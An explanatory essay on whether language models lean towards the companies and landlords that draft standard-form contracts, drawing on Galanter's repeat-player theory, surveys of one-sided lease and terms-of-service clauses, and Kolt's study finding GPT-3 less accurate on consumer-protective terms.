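# Do language models side with the companies that write most contracts?

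## What is a repeat-player drafter, and what would it mean for a model to take its side?

A standard-form contract is a contract that one side, usually a company, landlord or employer, writes in advance and offers to many people with little or no negotiation. Terms of service, insurance policies and most residential leases are of this kind. Much of the wording is boilerplate, standard text that drafters copy from one contract to the next. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text, including many of these contracts. People on both sides now use the models to read contracts, get advice on them and write them. The models may have learned the drafters' idea of what is normal as well as their wording. Few researchers have tested this directly, and some of them used models that are long out of date.

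### Repeat players and one-shot parties

The term "repeat player" comes from *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), in which the legal scholar Marc Galanter examined how a legal system that is formally neutral between rich and poor can still add to the advantages of the rich. He started from the parties instead of the rules. He called people who go to court once or twice in a lifetime, such as a divorcing spouse or an injured driver, one-shotters. Repeat players, such as insurers, prosecutors and finance companies, fight many similar cases. A pure repeat player expects more litigation, has little at stake in any single case and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. A one-shotter's claim is either very large relative to their means or too small to be worth the cost of enforcing. Galanter regarded the two types as ends of a continuum.

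Galanter listed nine advantages of the repeat player (RP). Several come from experience: ready access to specialists, low start-up costs for each case, familiarity with court staff, a reputation for holding firm, and enough cases to take risks in some for a better result overall. Two others matter more for contracts. A party that has done a deal before can arrange the next one to suit itself, so "It is the RP who writes the form contract" and asks for the security deposit.

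A repeat player can also play for rules, by lobbying for favourable ones and by choosing which disputes reach a judge. Suppose a landlord lets 500 flats on the same lease, and one tenant has a strong argument that a clause in it is void. The landlord can pay that tenant to settle, keep the clause in the other 499 leases, and fight a later case where the facts look better. The tenant will probably never litigate the point again, so has good reason to take the money. Galanter expected precedent to lean towards repeat players as a result, though he did not think this was the main force shaping the law. He also allowed that rules could develop in favour of one-shotters.

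Galanter's categories come from an article that Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, thought perhaps the most influential ever published in law and society. The categories concern litigation. For contracts, a repeat player is a party that makes the same kind of deal many times and so invests in its wording, and a one-shot party is one that rarely makes such a deal and usually accepts the other side's form. This stretches Galanter's definition, but his critics might welcome the change. *A Classic at 25*, a retrospective essay, objects that doing well in court has relatively little to do with the power of the "haves". Contracts that never reach a judge are an obvious place to look for other sources of that power.

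Repeat players are not always rich or powerful. Galanter's own counterexample was the homeless alcoholic whom the police repeatedly arrest. Not every landlord is a repeat player, either. In *Leases as Forms*, Hoffman and Strezhnev (2021) collected about 170,000 leases from eviction cases in Philadelphia and found that the typical landlord appeared in the data only once. But they traced around half of the leases to shared forms that landlord associations first wrote and websites later sold for a small fee. Here the repeat player is whoever drafted the form. Hoffman and Strezhnev also recount a student's interview with a lawyer whose form had spread through the city's rental market. He had abandoned the realtors' model lease because it drew attention to tenants' remedies, and his clients did not want him to "tell the other side how to sue us and when".

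### One clause in a lease

Suppose a lease's only sentence on repairs requires the tenant to pay for all of them. Whether this costs the tenant anything depends on the legal default, the rule that applies when a contract doesn't address an issue.

Before 1969, landlords in most American states owed no repairs unless the parties agreed otherwise, so the sentence would have changed little. Furth-Matzkin explains in *On the Surprising Use of Unenforceable and Misleading Clauses in Consumer Contracts* that most states have since adopted the opposite rule. In Massachusetts, the state she studied, the landlord must maintain the building and the equipment that comes with it. The tenant must keep the flat clean and look after any equipment the tenant installed. If the landlord does nothing, the tenant may in some circumstances arrange the repair and deduct the cost from the rent. The parties cannot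 sign these rules away, so the rules apply whether the lease omits repairs or contradicts them.

Other places have different rules. In England, section 11 of the *Landlord and Tenant Act 1985* adds to most residential leases a promise by the landlord to keep the structure, exterior and installations in repair. *Repairs under section 11*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, lists fixed terms of seven years or more among the exceptions. Maine's rule falls between a default and a prohibition. According to the guide to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Model Residential Lease*, a landlord can disclaim the duty to keep a home habitable only if the lease specifically charges a lower rent in return.

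Landlords' forms often contain different terms. One wording that Furth-Matzkin found in use requires the tenant to "keep and maintain the leased premises and all equipment and fixtures therein" in repair. It adds that both sides will meet whatever repair duties the law gives them, without naming any of the landlord's. She classed this wording as misleading, and clauses that moved the landlord's duty to the tenant outright as unenforceable. Most of the unenforceable clauses also reversed the Massachusetts rule by letting the landlord make a repair the tenant had failed to make and add the cost to the rent.

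Karl Llewellyn, a principal author of the American code on commercial sales, remarked in 1954 that engineers leave a wide margin of safety while business lawyers "tend to draft to the edge of the possible" (quoted in Boyack (2023), *The Shape of Consumer Contracts*). A void repair clause goes past that edge, since no court would enforce it, but it can still benefit the landlord because tenants assume the lease states the law. Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, tested this with 397 Massachusetts residents, using a clause on liability for damage. Each participant signed one of three leases. In one, the landlord accepted liability for his own negligence; in another, he disclaimed it, which Massachusetts law forbids; the third did not mention liability. Participants then imagined that rain had come through a roof they had complained about two months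 earlier and had ruined their television. Those who had signed the void disclaimer were about eight times more likely to bear the cost themselves than those whose lease stated the landlord's liability, and also more likely to do so than those whose lease did not mention it. In a follow-up experiment, the void wording made people less likely to look up the law online, and it still influenced how they saw their rights when they did look.

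A lawyer acting for the tenant would strike the clause and propose something closer to the Louisville Tenants Union's *Fair Lease Standards*, a template from a tenants' group in Kentucky. The landlord pays for every repair that the tenant did not cause. If work does not start within 48 hours of a report, the tenant can withhold rent or do the repair and deduct the cost. The template is as partisan as any landlord's form. It also requires the landlord to provide new carpet, blinds and paint every three years.

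The market term is the term most often found in contracts of a given kind, and it need not match any of these. It may be harsher than the legal default or about the same, and it isn't necessarily the harshest wording in use. Of the 69 repair clauses that Furth-Matzkin collected, the largest group was the 26 lawful ones, although nearly all of those focused on the tenant's duties and said little about the landlord's. A tendency to favour the market term therefore differs from a tendency to favour the drafter, even if the two often lead to the same result.

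### Where a model's defaults come from

A language model gets most of its knowledge of contracts from pretraining. Developers run a very large corpus of text through the model, which assigns a probability at each point to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of document, including a lease. What it writes depends heavily on the preceding text. It will tend to produce more of the same after the opening of a landlord association's form, and it should produce something much kinder to tenants after the first page of the Louisville template.

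Post-training turns this text-continuer into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on ratings of its own answers and on written rules about how it should behave. This stage decides much of what the model does when a request leaves things open. Someone who types "write me a lease for a one-bedroom flat" hasn't said whether they are the landlord or the tenant, but the model still has to write a repair clause. The model default is what the model writes when nobody has told it whose interest to serve. Post-training could push that default toward either party. Raters might prefer a lease that looks professional, which in practice means one that looks like a landlord's form, or the written rules might make the model careful to mention tenants' rights.

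### Four things a model might do

"Taking the drafter's side" could refer to at least four behaviours, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A model might misread a protective term. For example, a lease makes the landlord responsible for the roof, but when the tenant asks who pays for a leak, the model answers that the tenant does. This failure is the easiest to test because the contract states the correct answer.

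A model might also expect the usual term and miss an unusual one. This can look just like misreading, but it doesn't consistently favour one side. If most leases make the landlord responsible for the roof and this one makes the tenant responsible, a model that relies on the usual term will err in the tenant's favour. To distinguish this habit from a bias towards landlords, a researcher needs some unusual terms that favour landlords and some that favour tenants.

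Weaker advice to one side is harder to detect, because nothing in the answer has to be false. A tenant who asks about the repair clause might hear that such clauses are common and that it is wise to stay on good terms with the landlord, while a landlord who asks about the same clause gets a list of legal options. The natural way to check for this is a paired-role test, in which the researcher asks about the clause twice, once for each side, and compares the answers. The answers should differ somewhat, since a landlord and a tenant need different things. The researcher therefore has to compare how fully and forcefully the model helps each of them, for instance whether it tells the tenant about repair-and-deduct as readily as it tells the landlord about late fees.

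Finally, a model might favor one side without being asked to. For example, a user might ask for a one-bedroom lease and get one that makes the tenant responsible for all repairs. The model is then making a choice the user left open, with no existing text to misread and no client to shortchange.

None of these behaviours requires a motive. Furth-Matzkin likewise classified lease clauses by their likely effect on a tenant who does not know the law, and drew no conclusion about what the drafter intended.

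### Skewed compared with what?

A skew is a systematic difference in a model's output that favours one side relative to a baseline, so a study that reports a skew is incomplete unless it names the baseline. Suppose a model, asked for a Massachusetts lease, writes that the landlord repairs the building and the tenant repairs whatever the tenant breaks. These terms are roughly neutral compared with current Massachusetts law. They favour the tenant compared with landlords' harsher forms, and the landlord compared with the Louisville template, which includes new carpets.

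The legal default is the most obvious baseline. Boyack argues that people's existing legal rights are a better guide to what consumers would choose than company boilerplate, and that the law should disregard boilerplate whose only function is to reduce those rights. But the default varies from place to place, so a clause disclaiming habitability in exchange for lower rent may be valid in Maine and void in Massachusetts. And if Galanter was right that repeat players can lobby for rules and choose which cases make precedent, they have partly shaped the law itself, though the change in American landlord and tenant law since the 1960s suggests that their influence has limits. An official model lease such as Maine's, which the attorney general must now revise every two years, at least gives a researcher a complete document for comparison. A form negotiated by both sides would be better in principle,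 but residential tenants seldom negotiate one.

The market term can also serve as a baseline for a different question. During pretraining, if 80 of every 100 leases with the same opening go on to charge the tenant for repairs, the model scores best by giving that continuation a probability of 80%. The score doesn't depend on whether the clause is fair or even lawful. An experienced tenant's lawyer would make the same forecast and then advise the client not to sign. So a high probability for a landlord-friendly clause is evidence of what the model has learned about leases, but very little evidence that it would call the clause reasonable or recommend it to a tenant. The forecast can still do harm if the model drafts by writing whatever usually comes next. To find out whether a model goes beyond forecasting, a researcher has to ask it separately what leases usually provide, what the law requires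 and what a particular tenant should accept.

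## How one-sided are the standard contracts that companies write?

A model that predicts contract text well will reproduce whatever drafters usually write. Researchers have counted which terms are common in software licences, consumer terms of service, residential leases and AI companies' terms for their own products. In the larger counts, nearly every form favours the side that wrote it more than the legal default does. It is harder to say whether customers end up worse off, and there is a serious economic argument that they may not.

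### Scoring a contract against the law

In an early study, *What's in a Standard Form Contract?*, Marotta-Wurgler (2007) examined 647 software licences, the terms a user accepts when installing a program. She recorded how they dealt with matters such as warranties, liability, transfer to another user and technical support. Her index compares a licence's terms with the legal default, so a licence that only repeats the law counts as neutral. According to *Standard Form Contracts*, a critical review of this research by Zamir and Farkash (2015), she and her colleagues then looked for links between one-sidedness and features of the product, the developer and the way the sale took place.

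Boyack (2025), in *Abuse of Contract*, used the same kind of baseline for a wider range of businesses. She examined the online terms of 100 companies, with at least 16 from each of six sectors: retail, computing, streaming, financial services, social media and travel. Two researchers read every set of terms, once in the second half of 2021 and again by June 2022. Where the wording was unclear, they chose the most literal and least ambitious interpretation. They looked for eleven kinds of clause that a sale does not need and that only remove rights the customer would otherwise have. For example, they counted clauses requiring arbitration, a private process that replaces the courts, because the customer could otherwise sue. They did not count price and delivery terms, because a sale can't work without them.

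All 100 companies reserved the right to change the terms on their own. Ninety-eight excluded some types of damages, and 96 disclaimed the warranties that the law would otherwise add. About two-thirds required arbitration, and a similar share barred class actions, in which many customers with the same complaint sue together. Boyack could compare the first result with a larger sample, in which Becher and Benoliel had found the power to change terms in 490 of 500 companies' contracts.

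She also scored each company out of 14, where zero would mean that its terms limited none of these rights. A company gets up to five points for restricting disputes, one each for requiring arbitration, waiving jury trial, barring class actions, fixing the place for a lawsuit and shortening the deadline for filing one. It gets up to three for disclaiming earlier promises, warranties and privacy rights. It gets up to three more for limiting compensation, with one point for excluding types of damages, one for capping the amount and one if the cap is just a refund. The last three depend on how freely the company can change the terms, including whether it must notify customers and whether they can refuse.

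The average score was 10.4 out of 14, and no company scored below 5. Sling TV, Princess Cruises, Microsoft and Blue Apron all scored the full 14. Walmart, whose terms required arbitration, barred class actions and capped damages, scored 12. Amazon's terms did none of these things, and it scored 9. It avoided two points by not requiring arbitration or barring class actions, and two more by not capping damages, because only a company with a cap can get the extra point for limiting customers to a refund. It got nine of the remaining ten points.

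The score is a rough measure, partly because the clauses overlap. Arbitration has no jury and seldom allows class actions. A company that only requires arbitration therefore gets one point, while a company that also rules out jury trials and class actions in separate clauses gets three points for much the same effect. Boyack acknowledges the problem and also points out that a clause sending all disputes to Virginia adds only one point, although Virginia did not allow class actions.

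A bigger limitation is that the score can only count against a company. A shop gets no credit for a returns policy far more generous than the law requires. Boyack also left out clauses on who pays the legal fees, because scholars disagree about whether they hurt consumers. The score therefore measures how many rights a company takes away, which isn't quite the same as how bad the whole deal is.

A score that gives each clause one point can also miss how far a clause reaches. Cherry (2026), in another article called *Abuse of Contract*, describes online terms written to govern later, largely unrelated purchases, or to bind relatives of the person who opened the account. Such an arbitration clause would get the same point as one that covers only the purchase at hand.

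### Clauses that break the law

Most of the clauses in Boyack's survey are lawful, at least in most American states. A company may usually replace a legal default with its own rule, and courts usually enforce it. But a one-sided clause in a residential lease can be void, as the repair clause is in Massachusetts.

Furth-Matzkin's *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2017) examined 70 leases from Greater Boston. Fifty-one of them (73%) had at least one clause that Massachusetts law makes unenforceable, and 65 (93%) had at least one that was misleading. About a third of the landlords tried to disclaim entirely the duty to keep the home habitable. Marotta-Wurgler summarised the results in a review for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work.

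The omissions were even more uniform. Furth-Matzkin listed 26 provisions on tenants' rights and landlords' duties that a lease could have included, and every lease left out at least 19 of them. Landlords may omit many of these, but some disclosures are compulsory, and about half of the leases lacked them. For example, Massachusetts landlords owe tenants interest on certain advance payments, but more than 80% of the leases that required such a payment omitted this.

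Individual landlords did worse than commercial ones. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that some individual landlords may not know the law and may think their leases are fair. That fits the earlier finding that small landlords often use a form somebody else wrote.

Seventy leases from one city, many of them supplied by students, is a small sample. Hoffman and Strezhnev's much larger Philadelphia collection supports the same conclusion. Illegal and unenforceable terms became much more common in leases between 2005 and 2019, according to Penn Today's *Philadelphia tenants face increasingly hostile legal terrain*. But the leases in that collection all came from eviction cases, so they may not represent tenancies that ended peacefully.

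Stricter laws make more of the terms in ordinary company contracts suspect. European Union law presumes that a consumer contract is unfair if it lets the company change the terms without a valid reason stated in the contract, or if it forces the consumer into arbitration. Many of the American forms in Boyack's survey contain terms that could be presumed unfair under one of these rules. Lagioia, Jabłonowska and colleagues (2022), in *AI in Search of Unfairness in Consumer Contracts*, used EU law as their baseline for studying the terms of digital services. They concentrated on limits to liability, changes to the contract or service, termination by the company, removal of users' content, and arbitration. Any count of one-sided terms depends on which terms the researcher looks for. Boyack's list omits termination and content removal, though losing an account may matter more to a social media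 user than losing the right to a jury.

### The terms of AI products

AI companies write standard-form contracts too. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied the terms of 86 products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. They drew the products from a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited AI websites and a technology law firm's list, then dropped those that didn't fit, such as business services that rely heavily on private contracts. Their assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two of them read each set.

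Several of the clauses they counted also appear in Boyack's survey:

| Clause | Boyack: 100 companies, 2021–22 | Newman and Sawicki: 86 AI products, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms can change without the customer's agreement | 100% | 97% |
| No compensation for some types of damage | 98% | 97% |
| No implied warranties | 96% | 98% |
| Fixed place for disputes | 79% | 81% |
| Earlier promises have no effect | 64% | 67% |
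| Arbitration | 66% | 55% |
| No class actions | 65% | 51% |
| No jury trial | 68% | 40% |
| Shorter deadline for claims | 31% | 12% |

AI providers restrict access to the courts somewhat less often than the companies in Boyack's survey, and they limit their liability about as often. Some of the difference may arise because the samples are about three years apart and the terms of 19 AI products send disputes outside the United States, where class actions and civil juries are less common. Most AI providers that require arbitration still let some claims go to court, typically small claims or disputes over intellectual property.

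The harshest terms concern money. About 85% of the products have a clause meant to rule out negligence claims against the provider, and 84% cap or fix the damages. Caps that are simply a fixed sum range from $50 to $500.

The two sides' promises differ most on copyright. The terms of 75 of the 86 products require users to indemnify the provider, meaning cover its losses from certain claims, and most of these terms apply to any use of the service. If a user generates a picture of a cartoon mouse that looks too much like a famous one, and the copyright owner sues the AI company, the user could have to pay the company's damages and legal fees. Only two products, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, offer users any protection if the output infringes someone's copyright.

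Other terms are more favourable to users. Two-thirds of the products leave any copyright in the output with the user, although most providers also take a broad licence to use it. Only one set of terms expressly makes users pay the costs of a dispute, while several split the costs or have the provider pay some of them. Microsoft, which got the maximum score in Boyack's survey, applies the law of the user's home state to disputes about Copilot in the US.

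An AI provider's lawyers write its terms, so the terms are not evidence of how its model handles other people's contracts. But such terms add to the one-sided text on the web, and a model may already have written one set of them. The terms of Janitor AI, a chatbot service, refer to a "Netherlands County" in California, which does not exist. Newman and Sawicki suspect that an AI tool made it up.

### What customers might get in return

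Counting clauses can't show whether one-sided contracts are bad for the people who accept them. A company that faces fewer lawsuits has lower costs, and competition may force it to pass the savings on. The US Supreme Court used this reasoning in *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991) when it upheld a clause that made passengers sue in Florida. Justice Blackmun wrote that it "stands to reason" that passengers benefit through lower fares.

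Warranties illustrate the argument. A firm that keeps a warranty might charge more for the product, but it also has to pay the claims, as Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler point out. Suppose those claims cost $3 per customer and the average customer values the warranty at $2. Dropping it and cutting the price by $3 makes the average customer better off. If customers value it at $5, the same change makes them worse off, and a competitor could win them over by keeping the warranty and charging $3 more. So in a competitive market, a missing warranty could mean that customers didn't want to pay for one, but only if they notice what they are buying.

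Hardly any buyers read standard contracts. Under the "informed minority" hypothesis, a few careful buyers are enough, because sellers have to improve bad terms for everyone if those buyers avoid them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in a draft of *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, call this hypothesis a cornerstone of the economic approach to standard forms. They tracked people's browsing on software companies' sites and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part. It is hard to see how so few readers could make a seller improve its terms, unless they are journalists or reviewers whom other people listen to.

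More competition doesn't seem to help much either. Marotta-Wurgler's *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts* used the same 647 licences and found that firms with large market shares offered similar terms to firms with small ones. Terms were also similar in concentrated and unconcentrated markets. This also makes it harder to blame one-sided terms on monopoly.

Boyack takes the uniformity of terms across the companies she studied as evidence against the market defence, since customers can't choose better terms if nobody offers them. This is a good reply to the claim that shoppers pick their terms, but it doesn't refute the claim about prices. If nearly everyone preferred a cheaper product with fewer rights, competition would also produce uniform terms. Terms can also be uniform because companies copy each other's forms and insurers ask for liability waivers.

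Data on prices would help, but Boyack did not collect any systematically. She notes that Aldi, which had the mildest terms of the retailers in her survey, is a discount chain, but one grocer is weak evidence. A better test would compare prices before and after a law banned a particular clause. Until someone produces good evidence of that kind, the price argument is plausible but largely untested.

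Companies use arbitration clauses far less often when the other side is also a business. Boyack cites a 2008 study by Eisenberg, Miller and Sherwin, who found the clauses in about three-quarters of companies' consumer contracts but in only about 10% of the same companies' contracts with other businesses. This is the most telling evidence against the view that arbitration is simply a cheaper way for both sides to settle a dispute, since companies should then want it in both kinds of contract. Eisenberg and his co-authors thought the real purpose was to prevent class actions. The comparison is imperfect because disputes between businesses tend to involve more money, which could make going to court worth the expense.

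Regulators have also changed terms that the market had not. Boyack reports that the share of credit card companies requiring arbitration fell from 95% to 48% between 2009 and 2010, after government agencies raised concerns. In her own survey, financial companies averaged 7.8 points, compared with 10.1 to 11.5 in the other five sectors. She thinks regulation is the likely reason, though each sector's sample was small and mixed.

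In a separate defence of one-sided contracts, Lucian Bebchuk and Richard Posner argued in 2006 that a company with a reputation to protect may treat customers better than its contract requires. A shop might refund a regular customer who has no right to a refund, because an angry review would cost it more. It keeps the strict terms to use against the few customers who would abuse a generous policy.

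In an interview for NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print*, Marotta-Wurgler said that many people, particularly in small businesses, take pride in their work and aren't trying to get everything they can out of their contracts. This is one scholar's impression, and researchers can't test it by counting clauses. They would need records of how companies handled actual complaints.

The reputation argument works better for refunds than for void lease clauses, because a landlord can only be lenient with a tenant who asks, and a tenant who believes the lease may never ask. In Furth-Matzkin's survey of 279 Massachusetts tenants, over 90% had used their lease to find out their rights and duties, and almost half had relied on the lease alone. Only 3% had threatened legal action. The price argument is also weaker when companies can change their terms at will, because customers can't compare terms that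 may be different next month. The legal scholar Nathan Oman argues that this power lets companies experiment and find better terms faster. But companies would need some way to tell which terms work better for customers, and few customers read the terms at all.

Even if the defence is right, and companies are both cheaper and kinder than their contracts suggest, a model would still learn the contracts. Their harsh wording is on public web pages, while a manager's decision to give a refund anyway is in a phone call or a private email. Reviews and forum posts describe some of this leniency, but a lease or a set of terms rarely mentions it.

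### Contracts that both sides negotiate

In many contracts, both parties can affect the wording. Boyack calls these relationships horizontal in her earlier article on the theory of consumer contracts. When two large firms negotiate a merger or a supply agreement, for example, each usually has lawyers who will strike out the other's worst clauses. A consumer's relationship with a company is vertical, because the company writes the contract and the consumer accepts it.

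Individuals can occasionally do the same. In 2019, Harvard law students organised against arbitration clauses in the employment contracts of firms recruiting them, and firms removed the clauses. Few tenants or app users are in a position to try this.

The same indemnity clause can have a different effect in a negotiated contract. Newman and Sawicki give the example of a bookshop that could face a copyright claim for selling a novel it had no part in writing. The shop asks the publisher to indemnify it, and the publisher asks the author for a similar promise. Each promise puts the risk on someone closer to the writing and better able to prevent infringement. In an AI provider's terms, a nearly identical sentence puts the risk on a user who can't predict what the system will produce. A researcher who counted only indemnities would treat the two kinds of contract as equally one-sided.

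There is much less evidence on how balanced negotiated contracts are than on consumer forms. The gap in arbitration clauses comes from a direct comparison of the two, but it covers only one kind of term. Negotiated contracts can also be one-sided, since a large retailer can dictate terms to a small supplier.

American public companies have to file their most important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them online, so a developer collecting text from the web can pick up negotiated merger and loan agreements along with terms of service. Many other negotiated contracts stay private. Newman and Sawicki dropped four AI products for businesses from their sample because the companies typically relied on private documents to deal with customers. Companies have to put consumer forms where customers can see them. The public record therefore probably overrepresents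 forms relative to negotiated contracts, though none of these counts measured how much text each kind contributes.

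## Do models misread the terms that protect consumers?

Even one-sided contracts contain some terms that help the customer, such as a promise not to charge anyone without consent, or to refund some purchases that the customer keeps. Kolt (2022), in *Predicting Consumer Contracts*, put 200 yes/no questions about websites' terms of service to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. GPT-3 did noticeably worse on questions about terms that favour consumers. The model is now obsolete, and the result has more than one possible explanation.

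### How GPT-3 read twenty sets of terms

Kolt started with the 20 most-visited American websites in November 2020, including Google, Amazon, Netflix and Zoom. He replaced two that shared their terms with another site on the list, then wrote ten questions about each set of terms, on topics such as payment, liability, intellectual property and disputes. One question was whether a user could sue Zoom in a small claims court, and the correct answer was yes. He wrote the questions himself so that they could not have been in GPT-3's training data, though many of the terms probably were.

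GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time. Most contracts were longer than that, so Kolt gave it excerpts averaging 450 words. Each prompt consisted of an introduction to a question-answering bot, followed by the excerpt, the question and the word "Answer:". GPT-3 had none of the post-training that today's assistants get, so it continued the text from there. Kolt set it to pick the most probable continuation and asked each question once.

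GPT-3 answered 154 of the 200 questions correctly, or 77%. Guessing at random would get about 50%, and always answering "no" would get 55%, since "no" was the right answer to 110 questions. A more useful comparison is GPT-3's score without the contract excerpts, which was 60.5%. The excerpts added 16.5 points, so GPT-3 was getting much of its information from the contract. It also did better on questions that named the company. Kolt thought the name probably helped it recall what it had learned about the company in pretraining.

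### The gap between the two sides

Kolt sorted the questions by whether they concerned pro-company, pro-consumer or neutral terms. Pro-company terms, for instance, limit a company's liability or let it act without the customer's consent. Pro-consumer terms give customers rights or require the company to notify them or ask first. Neutral terms cover things like minimum ages and billing cycles.

| Term in question | Questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
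|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-company | 110 | 92 | 18 | 84% |
| Pro-consumer | 45 | 27 | 18 | 60% |
| Neutral | 45 | 35 | 10 | 78% |

GPT-3 was about 24 points less accurate on pro-consumer questions than on pro-company questions, and 18 points less accurate than on neutral ones. It was also confident in some of its worst answers. When Kolt asked whether any exception would allow someone to copy a Disney product, GPT-3 answered "no", although the terms allow copying with Disney's consent. It also answered that Instructure, an education software company, could back up a user's data without asking, although the terms state the opposite. Six of the ten questions with the worst combination of error and confidence were about pro-consumer terms.

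Across all 200 questions, GPT-3 tended to be more confident when it was right, so a user could have improved the accuracy of the answers they relied on by ignoring the less confident ones. This would not have worked for the pro-consumer questions, where confidence was not significantly related to accuracy.

The pro-consumer questions might have come with longer or more difficult excerpts. To check, Kolt used a regression, which estimates how a score changes with one feature of a question when the other measured features stay the same. His first measure scores each answer by the probability GPT-3 gave it, with a minus sign if the answer was wrong. A right answer with a probability of 43% scores +43, and a wrong one scores −43. Besides the side a term favoured, the regression took account of whether the question named the company, the excerpt's length and readability, and how closely the excerpt's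 wording matched the question's.

On this measure, pro-consumer questions scored 17.0 points lower than otherwise similar neutral ones. With so few questions, the estimate is uncertain. Its standard error was 5.9, giving a plausible range of roughly 5 to 29 points. Pro-company questions scored 1.8 points higher than neutral ones, with a standard error of 5.0, which was not a significant difference. Kolt's other two measures use the difference and the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Pro-consumer questions scored significantly lower than neutral ones on both. On the ratio measure, GPT-3 also did significantly worse on pro-company questions than on neutral ones, which is hard to fit with the idea that it was just better at reading whatever helped companies.

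Before any adjustment, pro-consumer questions averaged 16.1 points less than neutral ones on the first measure. The controls changed that gap very little, so the length and readability of the excerpts don't explain it. But all the features in the regression together account for only about a tenth of the variation in scores, so unmeasured differences between the questions could explain much of the rest. Kolt suggested that possible causes were biased training text, company-friendly wording around the relevant term, or harder questions, but said the study was not enough to distinguish between them.

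### Did GPT-3 favour companies overall?

A wrong answer about a pro-consumer term implies that customers lack a protection they have, while a wrong answer about a pro-company term implies that they have one they lack. GPT-3 made 18 mistakes of each kind on the 155 questions where the term favoured one side. Because these mistakes cancelled out, 110 of its answers favoured the company and 45 favoured the consumer, the same split as in the contracts, even though it misread 18 of the 45 pro-consumer terms.

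A reader with no preference for either side could produce the same result. Suppose they understand 44% of these 155 questions and guess the rest. Knowing that about 71% of the terms favour the company, they guess that way 71% of the time. They will get about 84% of the pro-company questions right and 60% of the pro-consumer ones, the same as GPT-3, because their guesses are wrong more often on the rarer kind of term. The gap in accuracy could therefore come from expecting the usual term, with no additional pull towards the company, though this doesn't show that GPT-3 worked this way.

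The two kinds of mistake may still affect consumers differently. A customer who wrongly expects a refund will find out when the company refuses, but one who wrongly believes there is no refund may never ask for one, much like the people who trusted a void clause in Furth-Matzkin's lease experiments. Equal numbers of mistakes in each direction could therefore leave consumers worse off, though Kolt did not test how people used the answers.

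### A small and sensitive test

There were only 45 pro-consumer questions, and eight more right answers would have brought GPT-3 up to its score on neutral ones. If the questions were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 8 to 40 points for the gap between pro-company and pro-consumer accuracy, and just below zero to about 37 points for the gap between neutral and pro-consumer accuracy. The regression gives a clearer result for the second gap because it also takes into account how confident GPT-3 was. There is decent evidence that GPT-3 did worse on the pro-consumer questions, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

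Kolt, an attorney, wrote every question, decided the right answers and sorted the terms by which side they favor. He acknowledged that other lawyers might disagree with some of these decisions. One of his examples was a term that lets a company back up personal data without consent, which some people would say benefits the consumer. By the same reasoning, someone could dispute whether the Instructure term, which stops the company from doing this, is pro-consumer. Reclassifying a few terms like this would matter in a group of 45.

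GPT-3 was also sensitive to wording. Kolt rewrote all 200 questions in more formal language while keeping their meaning. "Am I allowed to be paid for writing a Wikipedia article" became a question about whether contributors could "receive payment in respect of their contributions". Accuracy fell from 77% to 68.5%, a drop more than a third as large as the gap between pro-company and pro-consumer questions. If the original pro-consumer questions happened to be a bit more awkward than the others, that could explain some of their low score. The regression could not control for this, because readability formulas are unreliable on a single sentence. It did control for the readability of the contract excerpts, which made no significant difference.

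### Could a lean towards "no" explain it?

The regression also did not account for whether the right answer was "yes" or "no". People often ask whether they can do something or whether a company will help them, and if the relevant term protects them, the answer is usually "yes". A model that answered "no" too readily would therefore do badly on pro-consumer terms even if it had no bias against consumers.

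Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found signs of such a lean in five newer models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. He expected the models to agree too readily, as people do in surveys. He asked each model to choose between two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and then turned the same choice into a yes/no question. On 3,394 English questions about legal texts, all five models answered "no" more often than they had chosen the equivalent named option. GPT-4o chose that option 1,265 times but answered "no" 2,145 times. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

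Some of the additional "no" answers were correct, so the change in format partly fixed an earlier tendency to choose the first option. Braun also concluded that the models favoured the word "no" whatever it meant, but his results for questions beginning "Do you disagree" don't really support this. In those questions "no" corresponds to the first option, and all five models answered "no" less often than they had originally chosen that option. Still, the shift towards "no" was consistent on ordinary yes/no questions, which are the kind Kolt asked.

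It is less clear that GPT-3 also leaned towards "no". Braun notes that Tjuatja and colleagues found no clear pattern in older models, including GPT-3, although they used a different form of question. The mistakes Kolt printed went in both directions. GPT-3 wrongly answered "no" about copying Disney products and about whether Google would help someone whose content had been taken, but it wrongly answered "yes" about Instructure's backups.

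A lean towards "no" could explain the whole 24-point gap only if "no" was the right answer much more often for pro-company terms than for pro-consumer ones. GPT-3 got 154 answers right, so the strongest possible lean would mean it got all 110 of the "no" questions right and only 44 of the 90 "yes" questions. Even then, "no" would have to be the right answer about 46 percentage points more often for pro-company terms, for example 68% of the time against 22% for pro-consumer ones. A weaker lean would need an even larger difference. Differences this large seem unlikely, but a smaller one could easily explain part of the gap.

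Kolt's article doesn't break down the correct answers by side, but the full list of questions is in an online appendix, so counting them would show how uneven they were. A new experiment could avoid the problem by asking about each term in two opposite ways. For example, the New York Times promises not to charge users without their agreement. A researcher could ask whether it can charge someone without consent (no) and whether it needs consent first (yes). A model that merely tended to answer "no" would get one right and the other wrong. The formal rewordings don't do this because they kept the original answers.

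### Later models on the same questions

*LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tests that Guha, Nyarko and colleagues assembled, includes Kolt's questions in both wordings. The task's page, Hazy Research's *consumer_contracts_qa*, lists 400 yes/no questions and credits them to Kolt, but it doesn't show which side each term favours.

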